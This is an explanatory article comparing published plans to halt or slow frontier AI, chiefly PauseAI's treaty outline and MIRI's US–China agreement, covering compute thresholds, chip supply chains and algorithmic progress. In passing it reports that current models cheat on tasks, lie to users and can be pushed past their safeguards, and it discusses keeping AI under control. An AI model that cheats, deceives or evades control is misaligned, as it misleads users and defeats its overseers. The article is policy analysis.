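# Published plans for halting or slowing frontier AI, compared

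## What the plans are and the ideas they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell today. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and campaigners have argued that governments should stop companies from training more capable systems, or at least slow them down, until somebody has worked out how to keep such systems under control. A halt stops the training of more capable general AI, with or without an end date, while a slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately limited pace.

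Most calls to halt or slow frontier AI are a paragraph or two long. Few are blueprints, which are published plans detailed enough to show what governments would restrict, who would impose the restriction and how anyone would check compliance. PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and the AI Futures Project have each written one. Two other designs belong in the comparison because they work by different means.

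### The documents

The shortest plan is a web page by the campaign group PauseAI (2024), which wants a treaty banning the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely. The page's opening line mentioned GPT-4 in October 2024, but a later version (PauseAI, 2025) refers more loosely to "the most powerful general AI systems".

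MIRI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has written a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and restrict research. The agreement has fifteen articles, and the full report of November 2025 runs to over fifty pages with appendices. A conference version followed in 2026, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the articles for a wider public.

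Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote the policy book *A Narrow Path* (2024) for the campaign organisation ControlAI. It proposes national prohibitions, followed by international institutions, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

The newest plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* of July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. The PDF edition is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, and more than a dozen supplements contain the details. The project calls the slowdown deal it recommends Plan A and a longer shutdown Plan S. The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, and Rodriguez and Cox recount that it ended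 in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The two further designs date from March 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing treaty proposals and adds one under which a network of public AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay of about sixty pages, argues for fixed caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

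### Why the authors want to stop

All the plans start from some version of the premise that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems smarter than people. Scher and colleagues write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values"; to align a system is to make it pursue the goals its makers or users intend. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* says "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us." PauseAI allows that the problem may have no solution. Scholefield and colleagues are the most cautious, claiming only that no existing test can certify a model as safe. Plan A lets AI advance furthest, to the level of the best human minds, inside heavily guarded data centres. But the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that these protections would not contain a true superintelligence.

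The reasoning starts from how developers make these systems. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model scores well on its training tasks, and no one can tell from the weights what it will do in circumstances unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point to smaller failures as a warning: users can still get models to bypass their safeguards, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Extending this evidence from present systems to superintelligence is an extrapolation, which Scher and colleagues admit they do not fully defend. They base their case for a halt on the weaker claim that even a modest chance of extinction is intolerable.

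They use about 10% for that chance, as a figure many experts would accept. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, said 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10–25%. MIRI itself calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

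These numbers measure different things. Bengio and Amodei were talking about catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and the survey question was conditional. Most of the survey's respondents put the risk below one in ten. All the figures are personal judgments with no track record. I doubt more precision would change many minds, though a one-in-ten risk is already far above what regulators accept from a nuclear plant.

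The argument also needs a second premise, that a halt would be less dangerous than what it prevents. Scher and colleagues list drawbacks of their plan, including lost benefits, damage to industry and some opportunities for authoritarian government, but judge them smaller than the dangers it would prevent.

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is the usual sense of the term. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reserves the term for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Aguirre would stop development earlier, at systems that match the best humans in autonomy, breadth and intelligence all at once. No inspector could apply any of these definitions to a partly trained model, so the plans rely on quantities that are easier to measure.

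### Compute, chips and the things that erode a limit

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Its unit, the FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. A thousand of them running at 40% of full speed would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than that, and by 2025, according to MIRI, there were about thirty. To count mixed collections of chips, authors convert them into H100-equivalents, based on performance relative to one H100.

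A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which governments monitor, license or ban a run. Compute serves as a proxy for capability because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Thresholds are also practical because compute is, in a description quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find large clusters, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and auditors can add up the operations. But the link between size and capability is an observed pattern that may not last, and researchers disagree about whether to count only the first, largest stage of training or also the later refinement and the compute a model uses when it answers.

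The chips come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, and as of November 2026 TSMC in Taiwan still manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories. Chips already sold are harder to trace. China also has its own chip designer, Huawei, and manufacturer, SMIC, so no deal could control the whole supply chain without China's agreement.

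Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so it weakens any fixed limit over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit *L* achieves what would have taken *L* × *gᵗ* when the limit took effect. With *g* = 3, five years multiply the effective compute of a permitted run by 243, and a job that once needed a thousand chips needs about four.

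Estimates of *g* differ enormously:

- Scher and colleagues use 3. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, also arrives at about 3, though for the cost of running models, not of training them.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a halving time of eight months from Epoch AI, which works out at 2.8 a year, and a guess of 4 from Amodei.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and stresses how shaky the statistics are.
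- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the model that reaches each level of performance with the least training compute.

At a factor of 60 a year, a limit would loosen by a factor of 3,600 in two years, and annual revision would hardly keep up. But all these rates come from years of unrestricted development and might be lower under a halt. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would not cover that part of the gain.

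The fastest version of this erosion is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make very rapid progress by doing AI research themselves. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, it can find methods for building more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round of research. Scher and colleagues think this process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research, as of 2025, ranged from 2028 to 2033. Aguirre thought in 2025 that the explosion had arguably already begun. The timing matters for designing a halt because once a model can do such research, limiting training is no longer enough. Its owners can put it to work without training anything new, so governments would also have to police the use of AI.

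### From an open letter to detailed plans

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. The laboratories carried on training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

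Treaty drafts followed in 2023 and 2024, using numerical thresholds instead of a comparison with GPT-4. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global compute cap, which the parties would review in Geneva at least once a year. Tolga Bilge proposed a joint international laboratory with sole permission to train large models, and Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system of international certification. Scholefield and colleagues compared the thresholds in these drafts with those in three government measures from the same years: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

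| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may train |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Marks models with "systemic risk" |
| Biden executive order | 10²⁶ | Reporting |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Initial coverage of the bill |

Most of the draft treaties start their controls at far less training compute than the level at which legislators asked for a report. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That puts it under the controls in every draft treaty but below the thresholds in all three legislative texts.

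The Future of Life Institute released a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its one sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The 2023 letter set a minimum period instead of conditions. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice among the first to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported over 50,000 signatures, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

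Members of this broad coalition disagreed about what the Statement called for. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement is a single sentence and allows both readings. MIRI's draft agreement, which appeared the following month, is a treaty text and leaves much less room for interpretation. MIRI had already tried this form in a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That companion, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, disclaims any expertise in international law and offers its text as an illustration.

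Once the plans reach this level of detail, their authors part ways on six questions:

1. What may developers no longer do, and what may they still do?
2. How long does the halt or slowdown last, and what is its exit condition, meaning what must be true before governments lift it?
3. Who makes the decisions, and who inspects?
4. How much can verification achieve? Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement, and its hardest target is a covert project, AI development hidden from the other parties.
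5. Which comes first, domestic law or an international agreement? A national-first plan begins with domestic law, while a treaty-first plan puts the agreement before binding domestic limits.
6. What happens to those who refuse, whether a company that defies the rules or a non-party, a state that has not joined?

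## PauseAI: a treaty to stop training beyond GPT-4

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a chat server for volunteers. It now has groups in more than fifteen countries and a small paid staff under Maxime Fournes. PauseAI organises protests, conferences and letters to politicians, and mostly leaves policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. So its proposal is an outline for a treaty, with some numbers but no drafted articles.

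### The ban and its three tests

Under the treaty, governments would allow developers to train powerful general AI systems only if their safety can be guaranteed. The February 2025 version of PauseAI's page no longer names GPT-4 but keeps the limit in almost the same place. A model falls under the ban if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters (another word for the model's weights);
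- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers can expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

In 2024 PauseAI worded the last condition as "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so the new wording kept the same standard but made it measurable.

The parameter limit matters mainly for models that use only a small share of their parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word) and so need less compute for their size. Training an ordinary model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. An ordinary model with 10¹² parameters would therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP after only 1.7 trillion tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, a more typical amount for a large model in recent years, a model with about 110 billion parameters would reach it.

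The exam score covers efficient models that stay below both of the other limits. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but DeepSeek reported a score of 90.8% on MMLU. A capability test also stays equally strict as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then after four years developers could match GPT-4 with about an eightieth of its training compute. Such a run would fall far below the compute limit, but the model would still score above 86%.

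But somebody has to predict the score before training begins. PauseAI admits in *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* that this is hard, and a developer who wanted permission would have an incentive to forecast 85%.

Smaller models would need permits from an international agency, which would have to approve any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, which is a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins and less than the 1.5 billion of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The agency would also have to approve each deployment after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone.

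PauseAI does not want to stop narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It expects nearly all such systems to fall outside the ban because they are small. It deliberately left "narrow" and "general" undefined, since a powerful enough image or video model might pick up general abilities during training. This leaves some ambiguity about large specialised models. A scientific model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would count as general under the compute test, whatever its purpose. The permit rule covers AI models of every kind, so a medical model with two billion parameters would also need approval.

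### Liability, copyright and later limits

PauseAI proposes two further measures that would slow the industry. The first would make developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems, which should give developers a stronger reason to make the systems safe. The second would ban training on copyrighted material, which PauseAI expects to help with copyright disputes, slow the growth of inequality and delay superintelligence. Neither measure is limited to general AI, so both would also apply to the narrow systems that PauseAI wants to spare. The copyright ban has no exception for works that a developer has paid to use.

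The long-term measures respond to falling costs. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. Tracking large clusters would then no longer be enough. PauseAI therefore suggests that governments consider limiting two things:

- the publication of better algorithms, including methods for training across scattered computers and techniques that get more out of a finished model;
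- progress in hardware, from the machines that print circuits onto chips to new kinds of computer, such as photonic and quantum ones.

Its main example of a risky publication is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* also cites ALBERT, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT with an eighteenth of the parameters.

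PauseAI cites the laws against child sexual abuse images to show that governments can ban information. The comparison is poor, because police can recognise such an image when they see it and nobody has a legitimate use for one, whereas a training method is mathematics that also improves cancer diagnosis. In April 2026 PauseAI cited biosecurity, where researchers already hold back some dangerous findings. That is a closer match, because the same biological research can be both useful and dangerous.

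### The case for pausing now

PauseAI argues that the campaign for a treaty has to begin long before everyone agrees that the danger is close, because negotiations could take years. Nobody knows when AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe, so PauseAI adopts Stuart Russell's rule of acting as if the time left were as short as it might be. Waiting also makes a pause harder to win, because investment grows and more money goes into lobbying against it. Da Rui and Fournes add that governments are building AI into infrastructure and defence, which makes them more dependent on the companies they would have to restrain.

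Russell's rule supports preparing immediately, but it does not determine where to set the limit on training. It does not account for how likely the shortest deadline is, or for what people would lose if the danger is decades away. PauseAI argues that the loss would be limited, since most uses of AI could continue and only training of the largest general models would stop.

PauseAI also argues that companies and countries keep racing partly because each expects the others to carry on, and that an agreement binding everyone would remove that reason. Da Rui and Fournes think the belief that the race can't be stopped is partly self-fulfilling. PauseAI cites polls in which 64–69% of Americans support a pause, but scattered support does little for a politician who has to take on a powerful industry. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI in February 2026 that she agreed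 with it and needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". They see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better means if one appeared.

PauseAI demands strong democratic control of superintelligence as well as guaranteed safety, because even a perfectly obedient system would give whoever gave it orders more power than PauseAI thinks any single company or country should have. By April 2026 it was proposing a veto that would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries block the deployment of a safe superhuman system, or object to its instructions or the values its makers had given it. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment next year could still accept this argument, and solving alignment would not by itself end the pause.

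### Could a pause backfire?

The most technical objection is hardware overhang, the build-up of computing power that nobody may use for training until a ban ends. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the ban all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately, and AI might advance suddenly.

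*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and companies' own safety policies, extends the worry to better algorithms. It also describes how a pause might end badly: developers find a loophole, governments accept a safety measure that only looks sufficient, or the public decides that the campaigners raised a false alarm.

PauseAI replies that it would pause hardware progress too, and that nobody should lift the ban before AI is safe. The second reply assumes that governments will keep the ban in place until then, which *We're Not Ready* doubts. PauseAI also leaves the hardware pause out of its treaty measures and lists it among the long-term policies that governments "should consider", although an overhang starts to build on the first day of a pause.

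Algorithms may contribute more to the overhang than chips do. Over five years, Belrose's hardware trend would multiply compute by only four, while algorithms improving threefold each year would yield a 243-fold gain. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, but PauseAI concedes that limits on software would be harder for governments to enforce than limits on chips.

Another objection is that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI would let the agency approve some larger runs if their safety can be assured. That helps when there is little uncertainty about safety, but it is circular when researchers need the run to learn how to control such a model. If alignment research stalls for this reason, PauseAI suggests trying to enhance human intelligence with other technologies. That would add a very long delay, and PauseAI doesn't estimate its length.

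PauseAI has a better answer to the fear that careless companies would catch up with more careful ones during a pause. It agrees that the fear would be fair if the pause ended on a fixed date, as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have done. PauseAI's halt would instead last until developers can show that they know how to build AI safely, and latecomers would have to meet the same standard.

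The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of the opposite danger, that fear of AI could one day make all AI development taboo and deprive humanity of its benefits. PauseAI's remedy is to state clearly when development should resume, but it has given three very different conditions for this, namely guaranteed safety, provable safety and a broad consensus that developers know what they are doing. One participant in a forum discussion of PauseAI, *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, would have accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction from each new GPT model, which is low by the standards of this debate but falls short of guaranteed safety.

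PauseAI also expects politicians to weaken its plan, and admits that a poorly enforced treaty, or a pause in only one country, could be worse than no pause. Its only protection against this is to be consistent and clear about what it wants.

### A GPT-4 limit in 2026

PauseAI has not made clear where the limit now lies. Today's leading commercial models are far more capable than GPT-4, and the thirty or so models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 already exceeded the compute limit.

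Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the proposal has a clause on models already released. The ban applies to training, so on the most natural reading companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train successors. Newcomers would suffer most, because they could not train even a model weaker than those their established competitors already sell.

The deployment rule could have a harsher effect, because it permits a release only if the model has no dangerous capabilities. The capabilities PauseAI wants to restrict include writing code, planning strategically and manipulating people, and every leading model can write code. If governments applied the rule to products already on the market, they would have to withdraw nearly all of them, and they could not recall models whose weights are already public.

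More recent descriptions suggest a milder plan, but a government that wanted to adopt it would have to ask PauseAI where the limit is. Da Rui and Fournes want a moratorium on training "the most capable systems", which sounds like a freeze at whatever level AI has reached when the treaty takes effect. PauseAI's website index used similar words in May 2026. But the February 2025 proposal also referred to the most powerful systems, and it set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. In March 2026, PauseAI's page on backfire risks still used GPT-4 as its capability test. PauseAI has also defined a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, which could allow models well beyond today's.

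A ban on training may not stop progress either if existing models stay in use. Daniel Tan objects that PauseAI's plan dates from a time when developers improved AI by training bigger models, while more of the gains now come from giving a model extra compute while it answers a question. None of the three tests counts that compute. PauseAI's proposed limits on publishing runtime techniques would address part of the problem, but they are also long-term policies and would not affect methods that are already public.

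### The branches

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, but its treaty demand is almost the same. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, the group's founder describes a treaty to pause frontier AI until representative oversight is in place and development can proceed safely. The two groups differ more in what they hope to achieve along the way. PauseAI US calls the pause "a big ask" and wants the demand to widen the range of measures politicians will consider. It also lobbies Congress and looks for legal strategies to slow AI. PauseAI's international leadership stresses that it demands a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", although its proposal page urges the United States, or even California, to begin at once.

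The German branch's proposal differs more in substance. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence under international law. Governments would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that development is safe and with strong public approval, almost the same conditions as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets. PauseAI Germany also wants an international agency to approve training runs above "technical thresholds", but gives no figures for them.

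## MIRI: a US–China agreement to cap training and restrict research

PauseAI leaves writing a treaty to others, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written one. Its agreement would limit training more tightly than PauseAI's proposal. It would also ban some kinds of AI research, which is the plan's most distinctive part. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead because most frontier development happens there. They expect the halt to last until the dangers are under control, possibly for decades.

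The agreement of November 2025 revises the draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both texts contain the same numerical limits. The main difference is that the treaty would have put a large new international agency in charge, while the agreement leaves control with Washington and Beijing. The agreement is also stricter about medium-sized training runs. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, whereas the treaty would have let a developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days or ask for more time. The agreement's research ban is narrower than the treaty's.

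Scher and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the July 2026 conference version.

### The limits on training and chips

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training (further training after the first, largest stage) | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
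| Either kind of training | Above 10²² FLOP but within the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Either kind of training | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must declare it and keep it at a monitored site |

A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That would be enough compute to train an ordinary model of about 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. PauseAI's compute limit would allow a model ten times as large, trained on the same amount of text.

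To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer must disclose its code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. It may use only techniques on an approved list, so a secretly developed method would be useless in a monitored run. Officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities. They can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work they consider safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

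People could keep using today's models, including those above the training limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could stop large modifications. The post-training limit is meant to do this, and it also covers all further training of models that predate the agreement. In a single run, a company could train DeepSeek-R1 further with at most 2.5% of the compute that originally went into it. The draft, however, has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a series of runs that each exceed 10²² FLOP, but nobody would have to report a series of smaller runs.

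Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. The treaty required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Their plan is less demanding because it would not require anyone to delete a model.

The chip rule affects more people than the ban on large runs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same job. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to complete all this. That deadline looks unrealistic even to Scher and colleagues, whose timetable in an appendix allows two years to find the clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

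They chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size, running at half its full speed in a fast, low-precision number format, needs 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models but would find a banned run impractical. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is much easier to break, because on the same assumptions 16 chips reach it in 73 days, provided the model fits in their memory.

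The agreement also defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that. The draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### Why the limit is so low

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Formulas known as scaling laws relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, but researchers cannot use them to tell how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The formulas also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

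MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake. It calls its limit a "gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods available when the agreement starts are not enough to build superintelligence. It is also betting that 10²² FLOP would not be enough with methods developed illegally afterwards.

The size of the gamble depends on how long governments take to act. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025. If methods improve threefold each year, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would by then match one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025. But in the December 2025 post with the 60-fold estimate, MIRI forecast a twentyfold gain over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. A twentyfold gain would make a 10²⁴ FLOP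 run as good as one of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold for PauseAI's ban.

One online critic of MIRI's estimate found yearly gains of 16 to 26 times plausible for benchmark scores but thought they overstated progress in general. The estimate also measures only catch-up progress, meaning how quickly smaller training runs match what larger models can already do, rather than how fast the best models improve. So the limit might soon permit models as good as those of 2025 without bringing anyone close to superintelligence. Still, MIRI's figures suggest that 10²⁴ FLOP is a less cautious limit than it appears in the paper, and negotiators would probably have to lower it before signing.

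### Why MIRI would also ban research

Because better methods erode any limit on compute, Scher and colleagues argue that governments must restrict the search for such methods as well.

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored under the chip rule must shrink to a third of its size each year. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On those figures, inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers after roughly four or five years. With a twentyfold gain each year, they would have to start within two. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*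 gives "By acting soon" as its answer to the question of how to stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make the limits ineffective with little warning. A different approach to AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain, might need so little compute that the limits would never apply to it. People learn from far less data than today's models need, which suggests much more efficient methods exist.

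The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train AI across scattered computers outside monitored sites, or to get around the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

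An international office would sort this work into research that may continue under supervision and research that is banned. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went further. It restricted even small improvements to the methods behind frontier models, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

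Research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues mention drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Companies could also keep selling access to existing models. But if inspectors could not confirm that a data centre was doing only permitted work, its chips would have to be switched off, even if the models running on them were legal.

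The ban may extend to better training data, because the draft includes choosing and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models. This matters if Epoch AI is right about the importance of data. But enforcing this part of the ban would be awkward, because many people who produce good data have nothing to do with AI.

The revision seems to have created a gap in the research ban. The treaty covered research that made AI more efficient in "development, deployment, or use", but the agreement's list mentions only training methods. It omits research on better ways to run a finished model, even though Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover it. This matters because so much progress now comes from the compute a model uses while it answers. The list is not exhaustive, so officials could extend it, but a government that signed the present text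 could reasonably claim that such research was legal.

### The argument for a full halt

Scher and colleagues first argue that alignment research is not on track. Nobody can write a particular goal into a model's weights by hand, yet models are getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. The hardest problems may appear only when a model is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, which would rule out the trial and error engineers usually rely on. Neither successes nor failures with today's models can settle whether this will happen.

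Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work themselves. OpenAI set up a team for this purpose but has since disbanded it, while Anthropic still pursues the idea. Scher and colleagues allow that it might work if developers were far more careful than they are now. But they suspect that early systems would be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be too dangerous to use. The approach also requires the early systems to be either aligned already or safely under control, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. This question explains much of the disagreement between MIRI and supporters of a slowdown. Someone who thinks people can get useful research out of closely guarded AI has a strong reason to let AI advance further than MIRI would.

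Scher and colleagues next argue that racing is worse than stopping. Like PauseAI, they think that competitors keep each other in the race. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. A halt would also slow job losses and reduce the risk of misuse, so Scher and colleagues hope for support from people who do not worry about misalignment.

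That still leaves the possibility of something less drastic than a global halt. Scher and colleagues reject several milder policies:

- If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another country would probably do so in a couple of years.
- Licensing would not help, because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either.
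- Better defences would come too late against some threats. Biological weapons may always be easier to use than to defend against, and hackers with AI could strike before anyone had secured the systems they attack.
- Monitoring only newly made chips would leave enough old ones for a secret project.
- Waiting for clearer signs of danger is too risky, as PauseAI also argues.

The case against waiting also counts against the draft agreement, because it focuses on training, which is not enough once models can do AI research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By November, MIRI was citing anecdotal evidence that AI had begun to speed up development significantly inside AI companies. Models have become far more capable since then, and an agreement signed today would let people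 keep using all of them, which makes the permission to use existing models the most outdated part of the plan.

### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose any benefits more capable AI would have brought, but they do not estimate how large that loss would be. Exceptions for specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits, but not the discoveries that only a more capable general model could make.

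The United States would give up its lead in AI, though its lead in models is small if China is only six months behind. Inspections could expose trade secrets, personal data and military information, so the draft limits what inspectors may copy or take away.

AI companies and investors would also lose money. The training ban would take away the main product AI companies are investing in, and chip designers could no longer develop faster AI chips. The US and Chinese governments could also cap the number of chips factories make. If the US government took over privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

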